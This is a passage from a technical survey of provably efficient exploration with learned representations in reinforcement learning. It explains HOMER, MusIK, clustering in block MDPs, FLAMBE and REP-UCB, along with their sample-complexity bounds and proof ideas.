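for every x and a, with the same constant c throughout. Misra and colleagues call such observations *backward kinematically inseparable*. Seeing one of them reveals exactly as much about the previous step as seeing the other. Two observations are *forward* kinematically inseparable if every action leads from both to the same distribution over next observations, and *kinematically inseparable* if both conditions hold.

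Exploration relies on backward inseparability. Every policy visits x₁' c times as often as x₂', so a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a code also maximises the probability of reaching each observation with that code. The two good states of the lock are backward inseparable, so they can share a target, even though the forward condition distinguishes them.

Observations from the same latent state are always kinematically inseparable. Observations from different latent states can be inseparable too, but only when the choice of latent states is ambiguous. Suppose a latent state produces red images 80% of the time and blue ones otherwise, and the colour does not affect what happens afterwards. This could equally well be described as two latent states, one red and one blue, that always occur in the ratio four to one. No amount of data on observations and actions could distinguish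 the two descriptions.

Once HOMER has its codes for step h, it trains one policy per code, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that code. It cannot simply add one action to its existing policies. Suppose one action leads to the left or right room with equal probability, and another leads to the left room with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end. The second action is better for reaching the left room. But if both rooms open onto the same hall, the first action leads to the hall every time, and the second only 60% of the time.

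HOMER therefore retrains the policy for every step from h-1 back to 1, using a method called policy search by dynamic programming. At step t, the agent follows a random policy from the cover for that step, takes a random action, and continues with the policies it has already trained for the later steps. It then fits a policy for step t that chooses the actions with the highest average reward. The covers supply data from every latent state along the way, including states that the finished policy will rarely visit. Once it has a cover for every step, the agent runs the same procedure with the real reward.

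If N equals S and the total reward of an episode is at most 1, HOMER needs on the order of

S⁶A³H(S²A + log|Φ|)/η³ + S⁵AH⁴·log|Π|/η² + S²AH³·log|Π|/ε²

episodes, where Π is the class of policies. (The paper's theorem prints A instead of A³ beside log|Φ|, but the sample size in its algorithm implies A³.) The desired accuracy appears only in the last term, since the cost of exploring does not depend on the reward that comes later.

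HOMER does not need PCID's margin assumption and allows a random starting state, but it requires more of its function classes. The classifier's class must contain f for every possible ρ, which holds if Φ contains a correct decoder. The policy class must satisfy policy completeness, which means that it contains the best one-step response to any later behaviour, for every made-up reward. This is harder to satisfy than containing one good policy. HOMER also needs reachability, and if some latent state has a reaching probability of at most 0.01, the first term grows by a factor of a million.

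### Predicting an earlier action

Many practical exploration methods train a network to predict a simpler target, the action that the agent took between two consecutive observations. This is called inverse kinematics or inverse dynamics. The labels are the agent's own actions, so they are never wrong. But the network can predict them perfectly even when its representation has lost important information.

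Suppose a robot starts in an entrance hall and chooses left or right twice. It ends in one of four rooms, LL, LR, RL or RR, and the image of each room shows which side the robot entered from. A network can predict the second action from the side of entry alone, so it can give LL and RL the same code. If the agent then trains a policy to reach this code, the policy can succeed every time by going left twice. The agent then has no reason to visit RL and would miss any reward there. Misra and colleagues describe a failure of this kind with a random starting state.

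The network could not merge these rooms if it also had to predict the first action from the images of the entrance hall and the final room. That is the idea behind MusIK (multi-step inverse kinematics), which Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, combined with systematic exploration. Like PCID and HOMER, MusIK builds a policy cover for each step in turn. To build the cover for step h, it works backwards from t = h-1 to t = 1. At each t it maintains S partial policies, numbered 1 to S, that say how to act from step t+1 until step h:

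1. The agent follows a random policy from the cover for step t, observes x_t, and takes a random action a. It then picks a random number j, follows partial policy j for the remaining steps, and observes x_h.
2. It fits, by maximum likelihood, a model f(a,j|φ(x_t),φ(x_h)) that predicts both the action and the number of the partial policy. The decoder φ comes from Φ, and f is a table.
3. It builds S new partial policies that start at step t. New policy i looks up the pair (a,j) to which the model gives the highest probability when the final code is i. It takes the action a and then continues with the old policy j.

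In the example with four rooms, the backward pass for step 3 starts at t = 2. The decoder may still merge LL with RL and LR with RR, which leaves two useful partial policies, "go left" and "go right". At t = 1 the agent takes a random first action and then follows one of these policies. The model now has to recover both the first action and the policy from the final image. Each of the four combinations leads to a different room, so each room needs its own code, and the new partial policies together reach all four rooms.

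The final codes at t = 2 and t = 1 come from separately trained decoders, so code 3 in one need not mean the same as code 3 in the other. The model therefore also predicts j, because the agent needs j to choose which of the old policies to attach to its new first action.

The most likely action is also the best one, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes clear. The agent draws a and j uniformly, so the probability of a pair, given x_t and arrival in latent state z at step h, is

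P(a,j|x_t,z) = P(z|x_t,a,j) / Σ P(z|x_t,ã,j̃),

where P(z|x_t,a,j) is the probability of reaching z after taking a and following policy j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The denominator is the same for every pair. If three actions reach z with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0, then after an arrival in z they have probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the first is the best choice in both lists. The agent could not estimate the reaching probability directly, because it never observes z. Predicting its own choices gives the same ranking.

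The policies therefore have memory. The choice of j at step t determines what the agent does later, even if a later observation would suggest a different policy. Such policies generally need tables that grow exponentially with the horizon, but here the agent only remembers the current number and looks up the next pair, which takes about SA operations per step.

### States that are hard to reach

If no policy reaches a latent state often, the agent collects little data there and may learn to act badly in that state. Earlier proofs for algorithms like HOMER excluded such states by assuming reachability. Without this assumption, mistakes at one step might weaken the policy cover for the next, and the errors might grow exponentially with the horizon.

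Mhammedi and colleagues remove the assumption by comparing the learned policies with a different class of policies. For the proof only, they add an action "stop" that leads to a dead end. They then go through the steps in order and make every policy in the comparison class stop at any latent state that none of them reaches with probability at least ε'. Each such rule lowers the probability of reaching any later state by at most ε', so together they lower it by at most Sε', which is ε/2 when ε' = ε/(2S). So if the best policy reaches a state with probability at least ε, some policy in the comparison class still reaches it at least half as often.

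The rest of the proof works as if the environment were reachable. The regression error bounds the product of the loss from a bad action in a latent state and how often the cover visits that state. The agent may therefore be quite wrong about rare states, as long as it is right about common ones. A comparison policy either visits a state at most twice as often as the best policy in the cover, or stops there and gains nothing. The same product therefore bounds how much better the comparison policy can do, without a factor of 1/η.

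With enough data, the sum of these losses over the steps stays below ε'/2, so the new cover again reaches every remaining state at least half as often as any comparison policy can. The factor of one half does not shrink from one step to the next, because the earlier covers are used only to collect data.

The result is a set of policies that reaches every latent state at least a quarter as often as the best policy, unless the best policy reaches it with probability below ε. MusIK finds it within about

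A²S¹⁰H⁴(AS³ + log|Φ|) / ε²

episodes, where S now counts the latent states of all steps together. To find an ε-optimal policy for a given reward, the agent then applies policy search by dynamic programming. This requires a cover with accuracy ε/(2SH²), which raises the powers to S¹² and H⁸ but leaves the rate at 1/ε². No algorithm can improve on that rate, even when it observes the latent states. BRIEE, an earlier algorithm that learns only features and also does without reachability, has a bound that grows as 1/ε⁴.

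The other factors are far too large to be practical. A combination lock with 100 steps has 299 latent states, and 299¹⁰ is about 6·10²⁴. Mhammedi and colleagues describe this dependence on the number of latent states as loose and leave it as an open problem. The theorem shows that the bound does not have to depend on the difficulty of rare states, but it does not help to predict how many episodes a particular task will take.

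### Noise that has nothing to do with the actions

Multi-step prediction also helps when the observations contain irrelevant processes that persist over time, like the lamps in the robot's view. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduces the exogenous block MDP for this case, with the example of an agent that walks past a pond with ducks. HOMER's classifier can recognise an imposter by the position of the ducks, so it may create a separate code for every arrangement of ducks. Predicting the last action avoids encoding the ducks, but it can merge different places, even with a fixed starting state. The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues predicts which sequence of actions led to an observation, and it discards a sequence if the predictions cannot distinguish it from another. It needs on the order of (SA)²H·log(|F|/δ)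 episodes, where F is the class of predictors and S counts only the states that actions affect. These states must have nearly deterministic transitions. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) criticises this algorithm for also needing episodes with a fixed starting state. It shows that predicting actions from observations several steps apart, with a bottleneck on the representation, can recover the controllable state in full. Mhammedi and colleagues note that this guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) disputes that this kind of prediction is sufficient.

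### Clustering a finite set of observations

All these bounds depend on log|Φ|, so they are useful only if the learner can rule out most decoders in advance. Suppose there are |X| possible observations and any assignment of them to latent states is plausible. Then Φ contains S^|X| decoders, so log|Φ| is |X|·log S. As *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* points out, a bound proportional to this number scales no better with |X| than a tabular algorithm's.

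The paper instead treats decoding as a clustering problem, much like finding communities in a network. The agent acts at random and, for each action, counts how often one observation follows another in an |X| × |X| table. The algorithm computes a rank-S approximation of each table and describes each observation by its rows and columns in all the approximations, which contain its outgoing and incoming transitions. Clustering these descriptions gives a rough decoder. The algorithm then estimates the latent transition probabilities from the clusters, moves each observation to the cluster that makes its transitions most likely, and repeats these two steps about log(|X|A) times.

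Each action needs its own table. The paper's test case has two latent states and three actions. The first action usually keeps the state, the second usually switches it, and the third leads to either state at random. Averaged over the three actions, each latent state leads to either state with probability 1/2, so a combined table would not reveal the clusters.

The paper also proves that no reasonable clustering method can do much better. After K episodes, the expected number of misclassified observations is at least about

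|X| · exp(-I·KH/|X|),

where I measures how different the latent states' transitions are. The algorithm achieves the same form with a smaller constant in the exponent. To classify every observation correctly, a learner needs more than |X|·log|X|/I steps of experience, which is about 15,000 for the 2,000 images of the two-room example if I is 1. I is zero if two latent states have identical outgoing transitions and proportional incoming ones. This is kinematic inseparability again, although the paper derives it from a lower bound and not from a particular algorithm.

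For a single reward function, the agent needs at least on the order of |X|·log(1/ε) + SA/ε² steps to bring the average loss per step below ε. The first term is the number of steps needed to find the clusters, and the second is the number needed to learn to act once they are known. If the agent must be ready for any reward, including one that depends on the individual observation, the number of steps rises to |X|/ε², because the agent has to estimate how often each latent state produces each observation. With a million observations, ten latent states, ten actions and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the agent needs about 6 million steps for a single reward and 10 billion for any reward. A tabular method would need |X|²/ε², or 10¹⁶ steps, to be ready for any reward.

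Van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, turn the clustering method into a complete learning algorithm. The agent first acts at random until it has enough data to find the clusters. It then switches to optimistic planning and pools the data within each cluster, which allows smaller exploration bonuses. Over T steps its regret is of order

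H√(SAT) + |X|(S³A + SH³),

up to logarithmic factors. Van Vuren and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(AT) + |X|, so the algorithm is optimal in its dependence on T and |X|, though not on S or H. The best earlier bound contained |X|² in place of |X|. With a million observations, that bound gives no information until the agent has taken about 10¹² steps, although it covers more kinds of environment.

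Both papers assume that random behaviour is enough to explore. In any latent state, every action must lead to all latent states with probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor, and no observation may be much rarer than others from the same latent state. The combination lock badly violates the first condition, since a wrong action rules out the good states for the rest of the episode. An appendix to the clustering paper discusses a weaker condition, that the agent can eventually get from every latent state to every other. Each observation must also appear several times before the methods can assign it to a latent state. That is realistic for a large catalogue of discrete observations, but not for camera images.

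## Fitting a low-rank transition model by maximum likelihood

PCID, HOMER and MusIK predict something about the past, so they don't need to model the next observation. But they rely on a decoder, which rules out low-rank MDPs where several latent variables can produce the same observation. Model-based methods can handle these MDPs too. They fit the whole transition law P_h(x'|x,a), then plan in the fitted model.

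The learner starts with n recorded transitions (x_i,a_i,x_i') from a single step. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) chooses the pair (φ̂,μ̂) in Φ × Υ that gives these transitions the highest probability, which means that it maximises

Σ_i log⟨φ(x_i,a_i), μ(x_i')⟩.

Every candidate pair (φ, μ) must define valid probabilities, because otherwise the learner could multiply μ by ten and raise the log-likelihood by log 10 for every transition. In a small tabular environment, the best fit is the table of observed transition frequencies. For general φ and μ the problem is non-convex, as *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (2024) points out, and most papers assume an oracle that solves it.

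### How accurate the fit is

The usual proof in supervised learning shows that, with enough data, every candidate model's average loss on the data is close to its expected loss. The proof requires bounded losses, but the loss here is -log P(x'|x,a), which has no upper limit. Suppose a candidate is perfect except that it gives probability zero to an event that happens once in a million transitions. A thousand transitions will almost certainly not include the event, so the candidate's average loss looks excellent, although its expected loss is infinite.

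The mistake is harmless, however, since it changes the probability of any event by at most about a millionth. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measure errors in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event. To bound it, they use the squared Hellinger distance,

Hel²(P,Q) = Σ_{x'} (√P(x') - √Q(x'))²,

which is never smaller than the squared total variation.

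For a finite class and independent transitions, the proof is short. Let P* be the true transition law and P a candidate, and let Δ be the average of Hel²(P,P*) over the state-action pairs in the data distribution. Consider the square root of the likelihood ratio,

R = Π_i √(P(x_i'|x_i,a_i) / P*(x_i'|x_i,a_i)).

Expanding the square in the Hellinger distance shows that each factor has expected value 1 - Δ/2. The expected value of R is therefore (1 - Δ/2)^n, which is at most e^(-nΔ/2). (Without the square root, the expected value could be 1 even for a very bad candidate.) By Markov's inequality, the probability that R exceeds e^(-nΔ/2)·|Φ||Υ|/δ is at most δ/(|Φ||Υ|). By a union bound over the |Φ||Υ| candidates, the probability that R is within this limit for every candidate is at least 1-δ.

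But R is at least 1 for the model that MLE chooses, because the true model is in the class and the chosen one fits the data at least as well. Its limit must therefore be at least 1 too, which gives

E‖P̂ - P*‖²_TV ≤ 2·log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / n.

Suppose there are 10^20 candidate models, δ is 0.05 and n is 100,000. The logarithm is about 49, so the expected squared error is at most about 0.001 and the average error at most about 0.03. Squaring the number of candidates, to 10^40, raises the bound on the average error only to about 0.044. Halving this bound takes four times as much data.

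An exploring agent's transitions are not independent, because the agent chooses each policy using earlier data. *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback* (2023) traces the bound for independent data to a 2000 book by Sara van de Geer, and credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first proof for dependent data. The argument changes little, because the product still has expected value 1 if one divides each factor of R by its expected value given everything that came before. Uehara and colleagues rely on the same bound for their later algorithm, REP-UCB.

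### From the collected data to other policies

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the data. In a long combination lock, random play reaches no good states at late steps, so the fitted model can be arbitrarily wrong about them without lowering the likelihood.

Low rank makes it possible to extend the guarantee to policies that the agent has never tried. Let e(x) be the model's total variation error in state x at step h, averaged over a uniformly random action. The true transition into step h has low rank as well, so for any policy π

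E_π[e(x_h)] = ⟨E_π[φ*(x_{h-1},a_{h-1})], w⟩, with w = Σ_x μ*_{h-1}(x)e(x).

Because the vector w is the same for all policies, a policy affects this error only through its average true features one step earlier, a vector of d numbers. If two policies have average errors of 0.02 and 0.04, a third policy whose average features are halfway between theirs has an average error of exactly 0.03.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore measure coverage at step h by a matrix of true features at step h-1,

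Σ_{h-1} = λI + the sum of E[φ*φ*ᵀ] over the exploratory policies so far.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a one-step-back inequality, which bounds an error at step h through the transition from step h-1:

E_π‖P̂_h - P*_h‖_TV ≤ A · E_π√(φ*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ*) · √(λd + 2·log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/n).

Here φ* and Σ belong to step h-1, and n is the number of transitions from each exploratory policy. The factor A appears because π may always choose the action that the model predicts worst, while the data contain this action only once in A attempts. The first step does not need this argument because every policy starts in the same place.

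### The FLAMBE algorithm

FLAMBE, short for "feature learning and model-based exploration", alternates between fitting a model and planning where to explore. It keeps one exploratory policy for each step, all of them random at first. Every round has three parts, which Agarwal and colleagues set out most clearly in the conference version of their paper:

1. For each step h, the agent collects n transitions. Each time, it picks one of its H exploratory policies at random and follows it to step h, with random actions if the policy ends earlier. It then takes a uniformly random action and records (x,a,x').
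2. The learner adds these transitions to those from earlier rounds and refits φ̂_h and μ̂_h by maximum likelihood.
3. For each step, a planner computes a new exploratory policy inside the learned model.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns its current model.

The elliptical planner in part 3 looks for a set of policies that together produce learned features in every direction the model allows. It first sets Σ to the identity matrix and finds the policy that maximises the expected value of φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂ at the chosen step. It then adds that policy's average φ̂φ̂ᵀ to Σ and repeats. When no policy gives an expected value above a threshold β, it stops and returns an equal mixture of all the policies found.

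Suppose that d = 2 and there are only two policies, one that always produces the feature vector (1,0) and another that always produces (0,1). Both have value 1 at first. After the planner adds the first policy, its value falls to 1/2, so the planner adds the second. With β = 0.1, the planner stops once it has added each policy nine times, when both values have dropped to 1/10. In general, the elliptical potential argument bounds the number of additions by 4d·log(1+4/β)/β, which is 297 for this example.

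Each search is a planning problem in a known low-rank MDP, with φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂ as the reward at the last step. FLAMBE solves it by running LSVI-UCB, the algorithm for known features, on simulated episodes, which requires a second oracle that draws next states from the learned model. The simulated episodes take computing time but no experience in the environment.

### Explore or terminate

The proof must show that a limited number of rounds is enough. A state-action pair is *known* if φ*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ* is at most 1, where Σ is built from the true features that the exploratory policies have produced at that step. By the one-step-back inequality, the model predicts well for any policy that stays among known pairs. The model can be badly wrong only for a policy that *escapes*, meaning one with a substantial probability of reaching an unknown pair.

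If the new exploratory policy escapes, its features add noticeably to Σ. The elliptical potential argument limits the number of rounds in which this can happen, so in some round the exploratory policy hardly ever escapes. Suppose for now that the exploratory policy escapes whenever some policy could. Then no policy can escape in that round, so the model is accurate for all of them. Known pairs stay known, so this remains true in later rounds, and the agent does not have to detect when it first happens. Unlike PCID and HOMER, FLAMBE needs no reachability assumption, because pairs that every policy rarely visits contribute little to any policy's error.

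The agent still needs an exploratory policy that escapes whenever some policy could. It cannot search for one directly because φ* and Σ are unknown. It also cannot rely on the learned features in their place, because these can be misleading even when the learned model is exact. Suppose two coordinates of μ are the same function of x'. The feature vectors (1,0) and (0,1) then give the same distribution over next states, so the agent can assign either one to a state-action pair without changing the likelihood. As a result, the learned features may appear to cover both directions when the true features have covered only one.

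FLAMBE avoids this problem by planning one step further back, using the learned features at step h-2 to cover the true features at step h-1. In the learned model, the distribution of states at step h-1 is linear in the features at step h-2 under any policy. If the planner covers all directions of those features and the agent then acts at random at step h-1, the combined policy reaches any set of state-action pairs at that step with at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any policy can achieve, up to a small error. This includes the set of unknown pairs, even though the agent cannot tell which pairs belong to it.

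So far this holds only inside the learned model. But the model is accurate on known pairs, so the real agent either reaches the unknown pairs at step h-1 as planned or leaves the known pairs earlier, and both count as progress. The method needs two random actions in a row, one at step h-1 to reach the unknown pairs and one at step h to provide data for the fit.

### Three theorems

In the general case, FLAMBE learns an accurate model within about

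H²² A⁹ d⁷ · log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / ε¹⁰

episodes. The large exponents come from losses at several points in the proof. The model's error on the worst policy shrinks only with the fourth root of the expected squared error on the data. To bring the worst error below ε, the agent needs about H⁸A⁴d²/ε⁴ transitions per step in every round. The elliptical potential argument then allows about H¹³A⁵d⁵/ε⁶ rounds, and each round covers H steps. For H = 10, A = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the product is about 2·10^42, even before the logarithm.

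A second theorem covers simplex features, where φ(x,a) is a probability distribution over d_LV latent values. The planner can then be simpler. For each latent value, it finds the policy that is most likely to produce that value in the learned model, and it returns an equal mixture of these policies. The proof counts a latent value as known once the exploratory policies have produced it often enough. Every round makes at least one new value known until no policy can escape, so Hd_LV + 1 rounds are enough. The bound becomes

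H¹¹ A⁵ d_LV⁵ · log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / ε³.

With d_LV = 5 and the other numbers as before, this is about 3·10^20. The learner must build the simplex constraint into Φ, for example with a softmax layer. The improvement also disappears if d_LV is much larger than d.

The third theorem does not require sampling from the learned model, but it assumes reachability and simplex features. In Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, the agent learns the steps in order, with a single maximum likelihood fit for each. It plans by fitting action-values to real transitions, using the learned features of the earlier steps. The number of episodes is polynomial in d_LV, H, A, 1/η and 1/ε, and the accuracy ε appears only in a term of order H·d_LV·A²·log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/ε². The number of episodes used for planning depends on η but not on ε.

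Methods before FLAMBE needed only about d²H³A/ε² episodes for this type of environment, but they had to go through every function in the class. FLAMBE showed that an oracle-efficient algorithm could learn features in any low-rank MDP, and later papers improved on its bounds. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same goal with about H³d²A(d²+A)/ε² episodes, or 3·10^8 in the numerical example. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs H⁵d³A²/ε² episodes for a single known reward. Both still fit the model by maximum likelihood.

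### What an accurate model provides

All three theorems guarantee *system identification*, which means that for every policy π and every step h

E_π‖P̂_h - P*_h‖_TV ≤ ε.

The expectation is over the states that π visits in the real environment.

Given such a model, the agent can plan for any reward function specified later, without collecting more data. A prediction error at step h affects at most the H-h rewards still to come. Summed over all steps, these errors change the value of any policy by at most H²ε/2, so the policy with the highest value in the model loses at most H²ε compared with the best policy. For H = 10 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10.

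System identification also justifies using the learned features on their own. For any function V of the next state with values between 0 and 1, some linear function of φ̂ predicts the expected value of V to within ε on average, whichever policy the agent follows. With the reward as an extra coordinate, linear methods can therefore estimate the action-values of any policy. This guarantee concerns what φ̂ can express, and it holds even if φ̂ is very different from φ*.

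An agent with only one task may not need full system identification. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues objected that, in a real-world environment, this goal amounts to learning an approximate physics engine, and that an algorithm that waits until it has the reward might need less data. For example, a robot that has to reach a door doesn't need to predict how light flickers on the wall. Agarwal and colleagues list as an open question whether an agent that knows its reward can avoid learning the whole model.

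### What the next-state class has to contain

The flickering light also matters for the choice of Υ, because independent flicker affects the distribution of the next image even though it adds no latent states to a block MDP. With the next-room features from the earlier two-room example, μ(x') contains the probability that each room produces the image x'. Realizability then requires that some function in Υ correctly describes the camera's noise, the lighting and every other source of variation. Agarwal and colleagues note that a correct decoder implies part of this, since it determines which images each latent state can produce. It does not determine how often each image appears.

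Small errors in such a model add up across pixels. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise to 10,000 pixels, and every model in Υ overestimates the standard deviation of the noise by 5%. The total variation distance between the true and the modelled noise is about 0.02 for a single pixel but above 0.99 for the whole image, although the model may predict the next room perfectly. Maximum likelihood might still find good features, but the theorem no longer implies it, because the proof compares the chosen model's likelihood with that of the true model, which is now missing from the class.

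Even a class that contains the truth can be hard to write down. The probabilities have to add up to 1 for every state and action,

⟨φ(x,a), Σ_{x'} μ(x')⟩ = 1,

and no inner product may be negative. The definition of a low-rank MDP also limits the length of Σ_{x'} μ(x')g(x') for every function g with values between 0 and 1. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that there is no practical way to ensure this limit for a neural network, or even to check it, because it involves a sum over all states for every possible g.

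Dividing each inner product by its sum over x' would satisfy the first condition, but the learner would then have to compute or estimate that sum at every training step. The agent would also need the sum whenever it chose an action, because the normalised features depend on it. For images, the sum has far too many terms to compute exactly. Zhang, Ren and colleagues conclude that the maximum likelihood oracle is not generally practical, whereas Agarwal and colleagues expect that neural networks can approximate both of FLAMBE's oracles whenever optimising over Φ and Υ is feasible. The objection to the oracle seems justified for images unless the model class is normalised by design.

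Simplex features are one such design, because their inner products are automatically valid probabilities. The learner still needs a flexible family of normalised distributions over images.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues avoid the sum in a different way. They write the transition law as

P(x'|x,a) = p(x')·⟨φ(x,a), μ(x')⟩,

where p is a fixed distribution. The limit on μ then follows from a bound on the average of ‖μ(x')‖² under p, which the learner can estimate from samples. To fit φ and μ, they use *noise-contrastive estimation*. The learner sees the real next state together with K fake ones drawn from a known noise distribution, and it trains the model to pick out the real one. This resembles HOMER's test for imposters, and it requires only ratios of probabilities. As K grows, the estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate. However, their sample bound assumes that K goes to infinity,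 and they leave open how large the total variation error is for a finite K.

Agarwal and colleagues sketch an adversarial alternative, similar to the training of generative adversarial networks. The learner uses a class of test functions with values between -1 and 1 to compare each model's samples with real next states, and chooses the model whose samples are hardest to distinguish from them. These values are bounded, so the usual uniform convergence argument works again. But the test functions must be able to separate any two candidate models, and the true transition law must still be among the candidates. They left open, among other questions, whether an efficient algorithm could drop the assumption about μ altogether.

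## Exploration bonuses built from learned features

FLAMBE ignores the reward until it has an accurate model of the whole environment. LSVI-UCB, the algorithm for known features, is less wasteful, because its bonus sends the agent wherever it might find either a high reward or useful data. REP-UCB, by Uehara and colleagues, does the same with features it learns as it explores. The algorithm is short, but it is hard to prove that a bonus computed from imperfect features still sends the agent to such places.

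### REP-UCB step by step

Uehara and colleagues analyse a discounted problem, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. (The discount factor γ is unrelated to PCID's margin, which has the same symbol.) With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about a third of its value. The problem can also be thought of as an episode that continues with probability γ after each step and so lasts 1/(1-γ) steps on average, which is ten when γ = 0.9. This average length, the effective horizon, replaces H. The transition law and the policy are the same at every step, so the agent can pool its data from all steps. The reward function is known, and the total discounted reward is at most 1.

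The agent starts with a random policy. Each round then has five parts:

1. The agent follows its latest policy and stops at each step with probability 1-γ. In the state x where it stops, it takes a uniformly random action a and observes x'. It then takes a second random action a' and observes x''.
2. It adds (x,a,x') to a dataset D and (x',a',x'') to a second dataset D'.
3. It refits φ̂ and μ̂ by maximum likelihood to all transitions in D and D'.
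4. With the new features, it recomputes the matrix Σ̂ = λI + the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over all pairs (x,a) in D, and the bonus b̂(x,a) = min(α√(φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂), 2).
5. It finds the policy with the highest value in the learned model when the reward is r + b̂. This is the policy for the next round.

After N rounds, REP-UCB returns a mixture of the N policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

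The learned model is a linear MDP with known features φ̂, so the planning in part 5 takes polynomial time. Unlike FLAMBE, REP-UCB adds only two transitions per round and has no separate exploration phase.

### Why the usual proof fails

When the features are known, the estimated and true transition laws share φ, and their difference is ⟨φ(x,a), μ̂(x') - μ(x')⟩. Least squares makes this difference small on the data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that into an error bar for every pair (x,a), proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). If the learner also fits φ, the difference becomes ⟨φ̂,μ̂⟩ - ⟨φ*,μ*⟩. The two terms have no common factor, so the argument no longer gives an error bar.

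In the two-room example, suppose the learned decoder wrongly assigns one of the 1,000 images of room 2 to room 1. If the robot sees this image and stays, the model predicts that it will be in room 1 next with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.1. The bonus is still tiny, because the robot has often chosen "stay" when it saw images that the decoder assigns to room 1. The model's error is 0.8 for this image but only 0.0008 on average over all images of room 2, and maximum likelihood can guarantee only averages of this kind.

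The second obstacle is that the elliptical potential argument requires fixed features, but the learned features change in every round. Suppose the features have one coordinate for each decoded room, λ is 1, and the agent has seen 99 images of room 1 and one of room 2. If the decoder assigns all 100 images to room 1, the diagonal entries of Σ̂ are 101 and 1, so the squared width φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂ for images of room 2 is about 0.01. If the next fit separates the rooms, the entries become 100 and 2, and the squared width rises to 0.5. Uncertainty can therefore reappear after any refit, and the determinant of Σ̂ does not bound how often this happens.

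### The one-step-back inequality

A more general form of the one-step-back inequality from FLAMBE's proof, applied twice, gets around both obstacles. It holds for any low-rank model P with features φ and μ, so P can be either the learned model or the true law P*. Let f(x,a) be the total variation distance between P and P*, and let g(x,a) be any function with values between 0 and B. Suppose the agent has just taken action ã in state x̃ and now follows a policy π. According to the model, the expected value of g at the next step is

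E_P[g | x̃,ã] = Σ_x ⟨φ(x̃,ã), μ(x)⟩ Σ_a π(a|x)g(x,a) = ⟨φ(x̃,ã), w⟩, with w = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_a π(a|x)g(x,a).

The vector w is the same for every x̃ and ã. Now let ρ be the distribution of the state-action pairs in a dataset of size n, and let Σ = λI + n·E_ρ[φφᵀ]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

⟨φ,w⟩ ≤ √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) · √(wᵀΣw), where wᵀΣw = λ‖w‖² + n·E_ρ[⟨φ,w⟩²].

By the normalisation of μ, ‖w‖² is at most dB². In the other term, ⟨φ,w⟩ is again the model's prediction of g at the next step, but this time after a pair from the data. It can be bounded as follows:

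- Replacing P by P* changes the prediction by at most B·f, so its square is at most 2(E_{P*}[g])² + 2B²f².
- The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (E_{P*}[g])² is at most E_{P*}[g²].
- The policy π takes any given action at most A times as often as a random choice would, so the average of g² under π is at most A times its average under random actions.

Together these steps give

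E_P[g | x̃,ã] ≤ √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) · √(λdB² + 2nA·E[g²] + 2nB²·E_ρ[f²]),

where E[g²] is the average over real next states after pairs from ρ, with a random action in each. The left-hand side concerns any policy, including ones the agent has never tried. The second square root on the right contains only averages over data that the agent has collected.

### Optimism at the start of the episode

Uehara and colleagues first apply the inequality to the learned model, with the model's own error f in the role of g. Write L for log(|Φ||Υ|n/δ) and ignore constants. The pairs from ρ are those in D, and the real next states with a random action are the pairs in D', which is why the agent needs two random actions in a row. Maximum likelihood keeps the average of f² below L/n on both datasets, so

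E_P̂[f | x̃,ã] ≤ √(φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂) · √(λd + A·L + L).

REP-UCB sets λ to order d·L, which makes the second factor of order √((d²+A)L), and it uses this value as α. The bonus for a pair (x̃,ã) is then at least as large as the model's average error one step later, taken over all images the robot might see next. The bonus at the misread image may still be far too small to cover the error there.

The large λ is needed for a separate reason. The bonus uses Σ̂, which is computed from the data, whereas the inequality uses its expectation Σ. Because φ̂ also depends on the data, the two matrices must approximately agree for every φ in Φ at once, and the proof guarantees this only when λ is of order d·L.

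It remains to compare values. The simulation lemma, a standard identity, writes the difference between a policy's values in two models as a sum of one-step differences along the policy's path in one of them. Let V̂^π be the value of π in the learned model with the bonus included, and V^π its true value without the bonus. Then

V̂^π - V^π ≥ (E[b̂] - E[f]) / (1-γ),

where both averages are over the states and actions that π would visit in the learned model. Every state on this path except the first has a predecessor whose bonus covers the error. In the first state, the error is small for a different reason: the agent stops there with probability 1-γ in every round, so it has plenty of data. The result holds for all policies at once:

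V̂^π ≥ V^π - √(A·L / ((1-γ)n)).

LSVI-UCB overestimates the optimal value in every state, whereas REP-UCB's estimates are optimistic only at the start of the episode, and only up to an error that shrinks with n. This is enough because the planner maximises the value from the start. Earlier algorithms also used optimism at the initial state, but they had to search through all the models consistent with the data, which is computationally infeasible.

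### A potential in features that nobody knows

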